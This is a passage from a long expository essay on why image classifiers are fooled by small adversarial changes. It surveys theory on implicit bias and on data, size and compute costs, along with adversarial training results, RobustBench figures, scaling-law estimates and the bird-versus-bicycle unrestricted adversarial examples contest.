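The network gives every centre in class +1 a score of 1 and every centre in class −1 a score of −1, so it makes no mistakes on unaltered images. To fool it on an image from class +1, an attacker subtracts 1% of each centre in that class and adds 1% of each centre in the other. The subtraction lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and the addition lowers it to zero. These 100 changes each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so their combined length is √100, or 10. In general the combined length is √(d/k), so the network becomes more fragile as the number of clusters, k, grows.

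### What margin maximisation selects

For two classes, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling after the network has classified every training image correctly, because larger weights make its answers more confident. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their proportions settle down. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, worked out where they settle for a group of networks that includes this one. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the proportions approach a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for solving this problem:

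minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ × f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image

Here θ is the list of all weights and thresholds, and yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1. The solution has the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This is called margin maximisation.

In a linear classifier, small weights mean the score changes slowly as the image changes, so maximising the margin also pushes the boundary as far as possible from the images. In a network with hidden units, maximising the margin can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the images. In the example, the smallest ½‖θ‖² at which every centre has a score of 1 is about 0.14 for the fragile network and about 100 for the robust one. Most of the difference comes from the thresholds that keep the robust network's units inactive on other clusters.

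Frei and colleagues proved that every network meeting the first-order conditions classifies new images accurately, but that a change of order √(d/k) in length flips its answer on nearly all of them. Apart from its sign, the change is the same for every image. It also works on every network that training could approach, which gives another reason why attacks transfer. The theorem holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights, as long as training gets every training image right. It requires a two-layer ReLU network, training images from every cluster, a fair share of the clusters in each class, and clusters that are not too numerous or too similar.

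Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved an earlier version in which every training image was its own cluster. Their proof covered only attacks on the training images and required fewer images than dimensions. But in their experiments, the same change also flipped almost all the labels in much larger training sets.

The training set contains enough information for a robust classifier, even though the network learns a fragile one from it. If the clusters are tight, a program that copies the label of the nearest training image is also accurate, and fooling it takes a change with a length of order √d.

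These theorems describe where training ends up after unlimited time. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that ordinary gradient descent reaches the fragile solution in a finite number of steps. When the starting weights are small, every hidden unit learns an average of all the cluster centres in its class. The proof trains only the first layer and needs the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that would be 10 billion dimensions if the constant were 1. The researchers didn't try to find the weakest conditions, and in their experiment the averaging appeared with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

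Training can also favour a robust solution but fail to reach it in a reasonable time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but the remaining distance after t steps is proportional to 1/ln(t), so halving it means squaring the number of steps. Progress is this slow because the boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant while its denominator, which depends on the size of the weights, grows only like ln(t). The constant depends on the starting weights, so with lucky ones the boundary would need little correction. Smorodinsky and colleagues think it very unlikely that larger networks converge faster, but their proof covers only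 this two-unit network.

### Other activations and finer labels

If implicit bias causes the fragility, changing the network's design should change the outcome even with the same images and labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, tried this on the clustered task by replacing the ReLU with a function they called the polynomial ReLU. A hidden unit with weights w then outputs

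ReLU(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

If p is 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. For images of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ordinary output by the cosine of the angle between the image and the weights, raised to the power p − 1. In the example with 50 clusters per class, the cosine between a class's average and each of its centres is only 0.14. When p is 3, a unit that represents this average therefore responds to each centre only 2% as strongly as it would with the ordinary ReLU, while a unit that points at a single centre responds to that centre as strongly as it would with the ordinary ReLU.

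The difference appears early in training, when the weights are still small and change mostly in direction. All the images that activate a ReLU unit influence it equally, so it turns towards their average. When p is 3 or more, images closer to the unit's current direction have more influence, and the unit tends to turn towards one cluster.

Min and Vidal gave only a partial proof in 2024. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025) gives the full proof, showing that training without any attacked images makes a polynomial ReLU network with p above 2 almost as robust as any classifier can be on this task. The proof assumes tight clusters, small starting weights and a squared-error loss. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with a different common activation and a linear classifier were all fragile,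 while the polynomial ReLU network with p at 3 was close to the best possible robustness.

The effect also appears outside the data made up for the proof. When Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits, robustness rose with p, and accuracy on unaltered digits was slightly higher than with the ordinary ReLU. But the hidden units hadn't learned the individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement.

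Training with finer labels can also make networks more robust. Li, Pan and colleagues kept the ordinary ReLU but labelled each image with its cluster instead of its class. They proved that gradient descent then learns each cluster separately, and that merging the answers back into two classes gives a classifier whose robustness is of the best possible order. They also found that ResNet18 networks trained with all ten CIFAR-10 labels were more robust at sorting images into two groups of five classes than networks trained with only the two group labels. They found the same when the task was to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones.

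This supports the training-demands view, since requiring finer labels in training produced a more robust network. But Li, Pan and colleagues also constructed a network that gets nearly all the cluster labels right and is still fragile. Finer labels therefore also allow a fragile solution, which gradient descent happens not to reach. Standard training with all ten CIFAR-10 labels, or with ImageNet's 1,000, still produces fragile networks. If finer labels can make networks robust on photographs, they would have to be much finer than these, perhaps naming the parts of an object.

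Training directly for robustness can also lead to a different solution. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses linear classifiers trained on images altered within an L∞ bound, and proves that gradient descent approaches the classifier with the largest margin under attack.

The clustered task therefore gives some support to both the training-demands view and the network-property view, because the labels allowed both a robust and a fragile solution, and the ReLU network learned the fragile one when trained. It is doubtful that photographs resemble these clusters, so the result may explain little about the turtle. A linear classifier can solve the clustered task almost perfectly, but none comes close to that accuracy on ImageNet.

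### The cost in data

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were fragile. There might be no robust classifier, finding one might take too much data or too much computation, or researchers might not have found the right algorithm yet. The clustered task illustrates the last possibility, because a different activation function solves it. In other tasks the obstacle is the amount of data, which no algorithm can overcome.

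Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The average image of one class is a hidden pattern of d numbers, with a length of about √d, and the other class's average is the same pattern with the signs reversed. Each image is its class average plus independent noise in every number, with a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4).

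Suppose the hidden pattern has 10,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A single labelled image can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. Only 58% of those weights have the right sign, but there are so many that the classifier gets more than 99.9% of new images right. If an attacker then changes each number in an image by up to 0.5, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the classifier gets almost every image wrong, because the attacker can exploit the errors in all the weights at once. Averaging ten labelled images makes the weights more accurate, and the classifier gets about 99.5% of images right under the same attack.

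Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging is close to the best possible method. With an L∞ budget of ε, the number of images needed for robust accuracy is at least about

ε² × √d / log d

and averaging needs about ε² × √d, for budgets up to a quarter of the typical size of a number in the pattern. With fewer images than the lower bound, the expected error under attack is almost one half for any learning method, including ones that don't use neural networks. A single image is still enough for ordinary accuracy. For a fixed ε, the gap grows with √d, although the theorem leaves the constants open.

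The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every number in an image was either −1 or +1, with random flips for noise. Linear classifiers again needed many more images to be robust. But first replacing every positive number with +1 and every negative number with −1 erases any change smaller than 1, so one image is enough again. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and in Schmidt and colleagues' experiments a similar step greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust training. Photographs have no such simple fix, and on CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a network that resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones.

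Robust training may not need more labelled photographs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into two parts, one for whether the classifier's answer stays the same within the budget and one for whether the answer is right in the first place. Checking the first takes no labels. They proved that with enough unlabelled images, robust learning in the bell-shaped task needs barely more labels than ordinary learning, and a training method based on this idea improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

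Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn doubted that data was the main obstacle. They proved that if the right robust classifier is one of N candidates, the number of images needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of N. Even with 2ᵈ candidates, that number would be roughly proportional to d. A similar result holds if a neural network of limited size could have generated the images of each class. But the search might take impossibly long, since the simplest method is to test every candidate.

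The data bound applies to every learning method, so it is not evidence against neural networks in particular, but it limits what better training demands can achieve. If a training set is too small to determine a robust classifier, a network trained to be robust on it will resist attacks on those images but fail on new ones.

### The cost in size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than fitting them at all. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the output changes as the input moves. If a model with p parameters fits n training images of d dimensions closely enough, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

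L ≥ √(n × d / p)

About n parameters are usually enough for a network to fit n labels. But with only n parameters, the network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much its output can change for a given change in the input, must be at least about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Reducing L to about 1 takes n × d parameters.

Suppose the labels are random, and consider one function with Lipschitz constant L. In a concentrated space, such a function gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so it can't easily be near +1 on one large set of images and near −1 on another. Its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about eᵖ noticeably different functions, so unless p is at least about nd/L², probably none of them fits all the labels.

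The theorem has three main assumptions: the inputs come from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of such distributions, the parameters aren't astronomically large, and the labels contain some unpredictable noise. It applies to models that fit the training labels more closely than they could by learning only the predictable part. Without noise, a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly.

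Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet in what they called a highly speculative discussion. ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each, and they guessed that the effective number of dimensions was about a hundredth of that 200,000. Under the law, a robust network would then need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks that people were training to be robust on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet classifiers might not exist yet simply because the networks were too small. Their similar estimate for MNIST roughly matched the sizes at which networks had become robust in experiments.

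The ImageNet estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Most classifiers train on the 1.28 million photographs of the ImageNet challenge rather than all 14 million, and using the smaller number would by itself cut the estimate to about 3 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a study that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. At that dimension, even the full collection would require only 560 million parameters, which some networks already had. Bubeck and Sellke warn that such measurements may not give the dimension that matters for the law, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

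Later work has extended the law. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) finds that classifiers, too, need about n × d parameters to combine a low training error with stable answers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer networks, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and data points that depend on one another. The law depends more on the assumption of concentration. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped it in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, but according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), the lower bound for general bounded data is then only of order n^(1/d). For a million photographs with 150,528 numbers each, n^(1/d) is barely more than 1, so the law no longer requires a large network.

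Even where the law of robustness holds, the Lipschitz constant L measures only the function's steepest slope anywhere in the space of images. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data and still be almost flat on average, so a large L doesn't prove that most photographs have an adversarial example nearby. A large network isn't guaranteed to be robust either, because Frei and colleagues' theorem applies to networks of any width.

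The law covers almost any smoothly adjustable model, so it doesn't reveal a flaw specific to neural networks. It fits the training-demands view better, because a model needs to be large when it is trained to fit noisy labels closely. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the model's error reaches the noise level would avoid the problem. Stopping early would also have kept Nakkiran's network for black and white images robust.

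### The cost in computation

Even with enough data and a large enough network, training may fail to produce a robust classifier because finding the right weights takes too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a two-class task to show that this can happen. A simple linear classifier learns the task quickly, but small changes to the input can fool it. A classifier that withstands much larger changes also exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it. Yet any algorithm of a very common type needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions to find a robust classifier, even one that withstands only small changes.

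The robust pattern is hard to learn because of how the task hides it. In most directions, the data follow an ordinary bell curve. In a few randomly chosen directions, the two classes are far apart, but their distributions have almost the same averages, spreads and higher-order statistics as the bell curve. An algorithm that knew those directions could separate the classes robustly, but summary statistics of the data are almost no help in finding them.

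The proof covers algorithms in the statistical query model, which learn from averages over the data, each with a small error. The bound holds even if these errors are exponentially small. The model includes gradient descent, because a gradient is an average over training examples. It doesn't include methods such as copying the label of the nearest training image, though Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believed that those would fail too.

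This task shows that better demands can't always produce a robust classifier. Training could penalise every error within the budget and still not find the solution in any realistic time. The same obstacle applies to any program that learns from averages, including those that aren't neural networks. But the task was designed to be hard, and there is no evidence that the robust features in photographs are hidden in this way. Adversarial training made Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network far more robust, so gradient descent can find at least some of the robustness that ordinary training misses for photographs.

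## What happens when training demands robustness

The most direct way to test the training-demands view is to demand robustness during training and see whether the fragility disappears. Adversarial training does this by having the network learn from attacked images. The single-step version from 2014 left networks vulnerable to multi-step attacks, but in 2017 researchers at MIT trained networks that often withstood those too.

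### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the demand as one problem inside another:

choose θ to minimise the average over images of: maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here θ is the list of weights, x an image, y its correct label and L the loss. S is the set of allowed changes, such as all those that change no number in the image by more than 8/255. Standard training minimises the average of L(θ, x, y). Only the maximum is new, and it makes the demand much stronger. If the average worst-case loss is close to zero, almost no image has an allowed change that fools the network, so no attack limited to S can succeed often, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

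The inner problem is to find the worst change for one image, which is what an attacker does. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a method called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats this step:

x′ ← project [x′ + α × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x′)]

The number α is the step size, and "project" means moving any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's nearest edge. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

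The outer problem is ordinary training on the altered images. Danskin's theorem implies that this also reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily in the experiments.

A search like PGD can stop at a point where no small step raises the loss, even if a much more harmful change exists elsewhere within the budget. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at quite different changes to the image, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients.

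On MNIST digits, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, an adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. The accuracy of a network with the same design but standard training fell to 6.4% under a single-step attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack, while standard training gave 95.2% on unaltered images.

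Network size mattered a great deal. Very small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same class, although standard training on the same data made them accurate. Larger networks had lower loss under attack, as the theoretical bounds on size would suggest. The strength of the training attack also mattered. With a large budget, networks trained on single-step attacks learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produce but had no resistance to PGD.

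### Defences that failed

Researchers have proposed many other defences, but most of the early excitement about them faded when better attacks were developed. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, the creators of AutoAttack re-tested more than 50 defended networks and found that the original papers had often overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

Some defences had little or no effect. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, lists 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. Four of these published defences have robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network on the same list.

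In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that combines predictions from several resolutions of an image and several layers of a network. It seemed to rival the best robust networks with a small fraction of their computation. Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues attacked it and reduced its robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

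Real improvements can also look larger than they are. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a small module to a network with adversarial training. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.1% to 58.7% under a 20-step PGD attack, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training has held up much better. On RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues' paper scores 44.0% against AutoAttack, less than two points below the figure they published before that attack existed. The demand for robustness therefore changed the network itself and didn't merely hide its errors from a particular attack.

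### Robust accuracy today

Progress since then has been steady but slow. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench published in 2019 had a robust accuracy of 59.5%. The best figure rose to 65.9% for networks published in 2020, 71.1% for 2023 and 73.7% for 2024. The 2024 network, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has a clean accuracy of 93.7%. It still ranked first in 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

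Bunzel gives a higher record of 75.28% under AutoAttack, for a version of the same network with an added step that filters its internal signals. But stronger attacks listed on RobustBench reduced this version's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's.

On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy with a network of about a billion weights, trained on ImageNet and more than a billion captioned images from the web.

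That took about 12 times as much computing power as the previous best network, and the researchers estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without two shortcuts. They trained mostly on images only 84 pixels on a side with two-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. In a smaller test of this schedule, the second stage raised robust accuracy by 13 points.

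Their experiments also suggest that network size and training data have to grow together. Tripling the computing power to train a larger network improved robust accuracy by 0.2 points with only the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, but by 2.2 points with a collection of about 13 million. They saw no sign that the gains were levelling off, even at the largest scale they tried.

### The cost in accuracy

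Papers on robust networks rarely mention how accurate the same network would have been with standard training. Bunzel worked this out for the 186 robust networks that RobustBench listed in four tests:

| Test | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary network | Mean gap to ordinary network of the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
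| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ budget 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairest measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary networks often have better designs or more training data. But it covers only the 90 networks for which Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design.

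These averages include many old networks, and newer ones lose less accuracy. On ImageNet, robust networks published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, while those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. Wang and colleagues' network reached 83.9%, which is slightly above the median of 82.6% for ordinary networks in Bunzel's comparison, though well below the best, 91.0%. Their network had far more training data than most of the ordinary ones, so its score doesn't show that robustness no longer reduces accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images. Models adversarially trained on web-scale data were as helpful on unaltered images as models without adversarial training.

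Some of the accuracy lost when training for robustness may be unavoidable. Bunzel writes that Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent, not a result of poor training. In an invented example of how this can happen, every image contains one strong clue, a number that is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Every image also contains 10,000 weak clues, each with an average of 0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1, and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is nearly useless, but the sign of their sum gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

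An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can make the weak clues in an image of class +1 look exactly like those of class −1, while hardly changing the strong clue. To classify the attacked image correctly, a network has to rely on the strong clue even when all the weak ones point the other way. But it will then misclassify the 5% of ordinary images in which the strong clue is wrong. In this task, any classifier that gets 99% of unaltered images right gets at most 19% right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% right with or without the attack.

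In this example, accuracy and robustness conflict because the most accurate clues in the data are also the fragile ones. Other data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes suggest that common image datasets may too. On such data, the measured loss of accuracy would come from having too few training images, a network that is too small or the training method, rather than from the task.

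Another reply is that the usual definition of robustness is flawed, because it requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even if a change has altered what the image shows. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a definition without this flaw could reconcile accuracy and robustness. In practice, the new definition made little difference. On RobustBench, one of their networks has 89.0% clean and 63.4% robust accuracy, while a 2021 network of the same design, also trained on a million generated images, has 88.5% and 64.2%.

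Combining networks reduces the loss of clean accuracy more. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system, blends the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 95.2%, slightly above that of RobustBench's ordinary network, and its robust accuracy is 69.7%. A robust network of the same design as the one it uses reached 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% robust accuracy by itself. So combining networks can recover at least part of the clean accuracy that robust networks lose on CIFAR-10, while lowering robust accuracy by about one percentage point.

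### How far more computing power would go

If the training-demands view is right and the demand is simply expensive to meet, then more computing power should eventually meet it. The Livermore group tried to estimate how much. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images that AI image generators had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a curve to the loss under attack:

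loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are, because unrealistic images limit how much a network gains from more of them.

According to the curve, the best use of extra computing power, given good images, is to increase network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) at about the same rate. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights beat the previous best method's 267-million-weight network by about one point, with the same amount of training computation. A larger network, trained on 300 million different generated images, set the record of 73.7%.

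Extended further, the curve predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfectly realistic images. The researchers took this to be the human level. Getting close to it would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The record network needed a little over 10²¹ operations. Because the prediction extends the curve to nearly a billion times as much computation, it is better evidence that current methods are inefficient than that anyone would need 10³⁰ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that progress would depend on better algorithms and network designs.

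The predicted ceiling of 90% surprised the researchers, so they looked for its cause in the attacked images. Three of them classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the record-holding network. On average, they got about 64% right, clearly fewer than before the attack. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

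The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the picture no longer fitted its label. In some, people could not make out any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class. The attack had turned a picture of one thing into a fairly convincing picture of another, without changing any number by more than 8/255. (CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels on a side, which makes this easier.)

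Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people to 96.5%. Bad labels thus account for little more than a quarter of the network's errors. The remaining errors are on images that people could still recognise. The figures for people are rough because they come from three researchers who knew what the study was about. They also don't measure how well people would withstand attacks designed to fool them, because the attack targeted only the network.

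### Changes that the training left out

The formula for adversarial training covers only the changes in the set S. A network's behavior under other changes depends on whether it has learned something general.

Robustness falls quickly as the changes to the image get larger. On MNIST, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network dropped sharply soon after the attack passed the limit of 0.3 used in training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network design with adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, compared with 10% for guessing.

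Kinds of change that a network didn't train against are a harder test. Wang and colleagues collected results for ImageNet networks trained only against L∞ changes and measured their accuracy under two other norms. An L1 budget limits the total size of the changes to an image. At the usual value of 75, an attacker can raise 75 color values from zero to full brightness.

| Network | Robust accuracy, L∞ budget 4/255 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 2 | Robust accuracy, L1 budget 75 |
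|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest network | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Some resistance carries over, since a network without adversarial training would score close to zero in every column, but much of it is lost under the L1 norm. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* had already concluded that adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. *Auto-ART* describes a later benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most harmful attack, accuracy was worse than random guessing.

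All of these attacks are calculated changes to pixels. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) instead laid translucent coloured patterns of geometric shapes over photographs, without calculating anything from the network under attack. Six people who sorted such pictures into ten classes got more than 93% right, even when the patterns were about half opaque. Several well-known networks did much worse, even with fainter patterns.

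Zimmerli and colleagues then retrained three copies of an ordinary ResNet50 network with patterns over half of the training photographs. The copies became much better at ignoring the patterns, including those with shapes that had not appeared in training, but they did not improve on patterns in new colours. The networks had learned to ignore shapes in particular colours, whereas the researchers had hoped for something closer to a person's ability to look past whatever is in the way.

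### When the right answer changes

Training can also demand too much robustness. Training within a budget teaches a network to keep its answer the same, even for some changes that should alter it. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied this failure, called excessive invariance, in which an alteration changes what people see but not the network's answer.

Training a network to give the same label to an image after any change up to a set L2 length can force it to misclassify handwritten digits. Suppose that closing the gaps in a 3 to make an 8 means turning 16 pixels from black (0) to white (1). That change has an L2 length of √16, or 4. A barely noticeable change of 0.15 to all 784 pixels has a length of 4.2. A limit large enough to include the faint change therefore also includes the change that makes an 8, and a network that met the demand perfectly would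 have to call the 8 a 3.

Large L∞ budgets have the same problem. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which leaves nothing to classify. They mentioned this because an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. The accuracy was that high only because the paper used a weak attack.

Even the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is apparently large enough to produce invalid images. An altered horse may look like another animal to people, but the correct answer in the test is still "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks during training create such images too. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network to give answers that people would consider wrong.

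A smaller budget would reduce this problem but cover less of the space of images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, note that the training objective doesn't directly specify where the borders between classes should lie outside the budget, and they found that robust networks often disagree with people there. No single distance seems to separate the changes that matter to people from those that don't, because a short stroke can matter more than a faint change to the whole picture.

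### Two readings of the results

One reading is that training for robustness works but requires large networks and a lot of data. Adversarial training raises a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from zero to more than 70% without changing the basic kind of network. Robust accuracy keeps rising as networks and training sets grow, and theoretical bounds also suggest that robustness requires more data and larger networks. Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test. On this reading, the training-demands view is broadly right, and the turtle was classified as a rifle because nobody had trained a large enough network on enough data to resist such patterns.

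The other reading is that adversarial training treats a symptom. A network that recognised objects as people do would not need separate training for each norm, perturbation budget and set of colours. A commenter on Davis's post made a similar objection. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations for 32-by-32-pixel images fits this reading well, since people manage the same task without training on attacked images.

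The readings imply different results for changes left out of training. If adversarial training only suppresses the particular errors it finds, scaling it up should help mainly against the kind and size of change used in training. Wang and colleagues' results count against that. Their network beat the best earlier ones by 11.4 points under the L∞ norm used in training, and also by 14.2 points under L2 and 12.9 under L1. Zimmerli and colleagues' results with coloured patterns support the suppression reading, although they retrained a much smaller network, and only for three passes through the data. Neither group tested whether a network as large as Wang and colleagues' would also learn to ignore patterns in new colours.

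## Whether an easier task and the right to abstain remove confident errors

The MetaFilter user who complained about the turtle headlines guessed that a classifier designed only to tell turtles from guns might be almost impossible to attack. An ImageNet classifier has a harder task, because it must name one of 1,000 classes for every image. If the number of classes and the forced answer cause the absurd errors, the errors should disappear when there are only two very different classes and the classifier may abstain, or decline to name a class. In 2018 researchers designed a contest to test this.

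### Birds and bicycles

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues invited defenders to submit classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers to try to fool them. They chose birds and bicycles because people tell them apart easily and networks can reach perfect accuracy on unaltered photographs, yet a hand-written program could not do the task.

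The aim was a classifier that never makes a confident error. It could abstain on any image an attacker sent, but a single wrong answer broke the defence. It also had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary photographs correctly, which ruled out classifiers that always abstain. Attackers had the full code and weights. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money, though the organisers had not yet settled the amount.

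The challenge set no limit on how much attackers could change an image. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) suggested that they might photograph birds, render them in 3D, edit existing pictures or use an image generator. Because there was no original photograph to supply the right answer, people had to judge every image. At least three judges had to agree that the image definitely contained one of the two objects and definitely did not contain the other. The object also had to look real, fill at least half of the picture and be completely visible.

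These conditions made the defender's task easier by excluding toy birds, half-hidden bicycles and birds riding bicycles, but they were still hard to define precisely. The questions listed on the project's website, as indexed by Ecosyste.ms, include one about which of the supplied images were unambiguous and another about what "occluded" meant.

Before the main contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. One, called SPSA, changes pixels within an L∞ budget and estimates the gradient by observing how the network's outputs respond. The boundary attack uses only the network's final answers, and moves along the border between the classes in search of a small L2 change. A third attack tries many combinations of shifts and rotations. The organisers later added common corruptions such as noise and blur. The contest's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives the results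 as accuracy at 80% coverage, which means that the network could abstain on a fifth of the images:

| Network | Unaltered | Corruptions | Shifts and rotations | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on ImageNet | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Standard training on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
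| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

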